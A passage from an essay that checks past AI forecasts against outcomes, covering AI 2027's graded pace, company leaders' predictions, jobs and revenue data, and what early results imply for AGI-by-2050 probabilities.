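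Forecasters were also overconfident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions such as how AI would rank against human contestants in a programming contest. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (2025), he found that the ranges for this question were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. He found the same on his other questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who did not.

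### Company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks this as a failure. It is a weak source, but Anthropic's own figures support it. Claude wrote a little over 80% of the company's new code in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, and few companies use AI as heavily.

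Elon Musk also loses marks on the scorecard for predicting AGI by the end of 2025. According to the scorecard, he has predicted AGI for the following year several years in a row, moving the date each January.

Todd finds company leaders only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits that rule, at least inside his own company, but Musk's repeated postponements do not. In January 2025, company leaders said AGI was two to five years away. If the same factor of one to three applied, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040, but the factor may not stay the same for a much harder achievement.

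### AI 2027 and other scenarios

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to score because it gives dated numbers for test results, revenue and computing power. It ends with superintelligence in late 2027. In early 2026 its writers compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened and expressed the result as a pace relative to the scenario. If AI takes ten months to reach a test score that the scenario has it reaching in six and a half, the pace is 65%.

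The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure comes from averaging within each category of prediction first. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the writers consider AI's abilities a better guide to the pace than the size of data centres. They graded their own predictions, though the method they chose gave a lower score than the plain average.

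Some individual predictions were close. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. The best score was 80% in August and 82% at the end of September, according to *Checking in on AI-2027*. The scenario also predicted that agents for everyday tasks would struggle to find users, which *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* counts as correct. But it gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, when the real lead was at most about two. The AI Futures Project also admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025.

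The pace has since risen to between 70% and 90%, according to Todd. Revenue has exceeded the scenario's figure of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion.

The scenario covers about two and three-quarter years, from its publication to the end of 2027. At 70% to 90% of that pace, the same events would take 3.1 to 3.9 years and end between spring 2028 and early 2029. To end in 2045, they would have to average about 14% of the scenario's pace.

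That comparison makes the early date look more plausible than it should, because the scenario's final year depends on AI speeding up AI research, and none of the predictions graded so far tests that part. The writers also expect computing power to grow more slowly later. When they allowed for this, the end date implied by a 65% pace moved from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

Other predictions have a mixed record. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. A forum post, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades eight of the essay's major predictions after two years. It rates three as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts and rated 33 (48%) correct, 13 partly correct and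 23 wrong. That hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time.

### Jobs, growth and adoption

The economy has changed much less than the test scores. Todd says AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen broadly agree in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), though they find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

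AI adoption has slightly exceeded forecasts, though from a low base. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

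Much of this record fits Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

Revenue is an exception because it has grown faster than forecast. Even the AI Digest respondents, who were more optimistic than almost anyone, underestimated it by nearly half. Many expected it to double or triple in 2025, but it grew almost fivefold. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers evidently find AI useful enough to pay for, even if national statistics do not yet show much effect.

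### Whether early results make the 2040s too late

Forecasters who put AGI in the 2040s because they expected slow progress on tests now have less reason for that date. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected HLMI in 2042 and the solution of a Millennium-type problem 12 years later. These dates are consistent, because human mathematicians have not solved these problems either. But if the Navier–Stokes proof holds, a milestone they expected after HLMI came first, which suggests that they poorly understood how AI would progress toward HLMI.

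Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. If a milestone forecast for 2054 is reached in 2026, we know immediately that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054. Nearly all the known errors in long-range forecasts will therefore be cases where AI arrived sooner than expected. Questions with a fixed end date are a fairer test because forecasters can miss in either direction. On those questions, the XPT and LEAP forecasters underestimated AI progress, while the AI Digest respondents were about right on several tests.

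The date of AGI also depends on the last abilities to arrive. Suppose a forecaster expected superhuman mathematics in 2035, superhuman programming in 2032 and competent management of a business in 2045. If mathematics and programming both arrived in 2026, the forecaster would have been badly wrong about two of the three but could still reasonably expect AGI in 2045.

Ege Erdil's late date rests on this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI says that he and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagree mainly about what benchmarks show, less about how fast scores will rise. The AI Digest survey gives his side some support. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. The XPT likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views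 about long-term risks. That result concerns risk, not the date of AGI, but it shows that a good short-term record may be a poor guide to how well someone predicts distant events.

By a rough calculation, the XPT results alone should raise the probability of AGI by 2050 from 33% to 38% for a reader who initially trusted the experts and superforecasters equally. The 33% is the average of the two groups' forecasts that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, which were 45.5% for the experts and 20.5% for the superforecasters. The experts had given the observed AI results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the four related results count as one surprise, the reader should now put about 72% of their trust in the experts, which gives the 38%. Counting them as four independent surprises would raise the probability only to 45%.

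This calculation leaves out people who expected faster progress than the experts did, even though the results supported their views the most. It also assumes that groups who were right about test scores are more reliable about AGI, which Erdil's side disputes.

The best reply to Erdil is that the abilities may not be independent, because the same training methods might work for messier tasks and better programming might speed up AI research. The surprise in revenue supports this reply more than another high test score would, because paying customers use AI for real work. The support would be stronger if the revenue growth came from jobs unlike programming.

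The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts' forecast will have made the outcome nine times as likely as the superforecasters' did. If he has not, the superforecasters will be favoured by a ratio of only 1.09 to 1, which would be almost no evidence about the 2040s.
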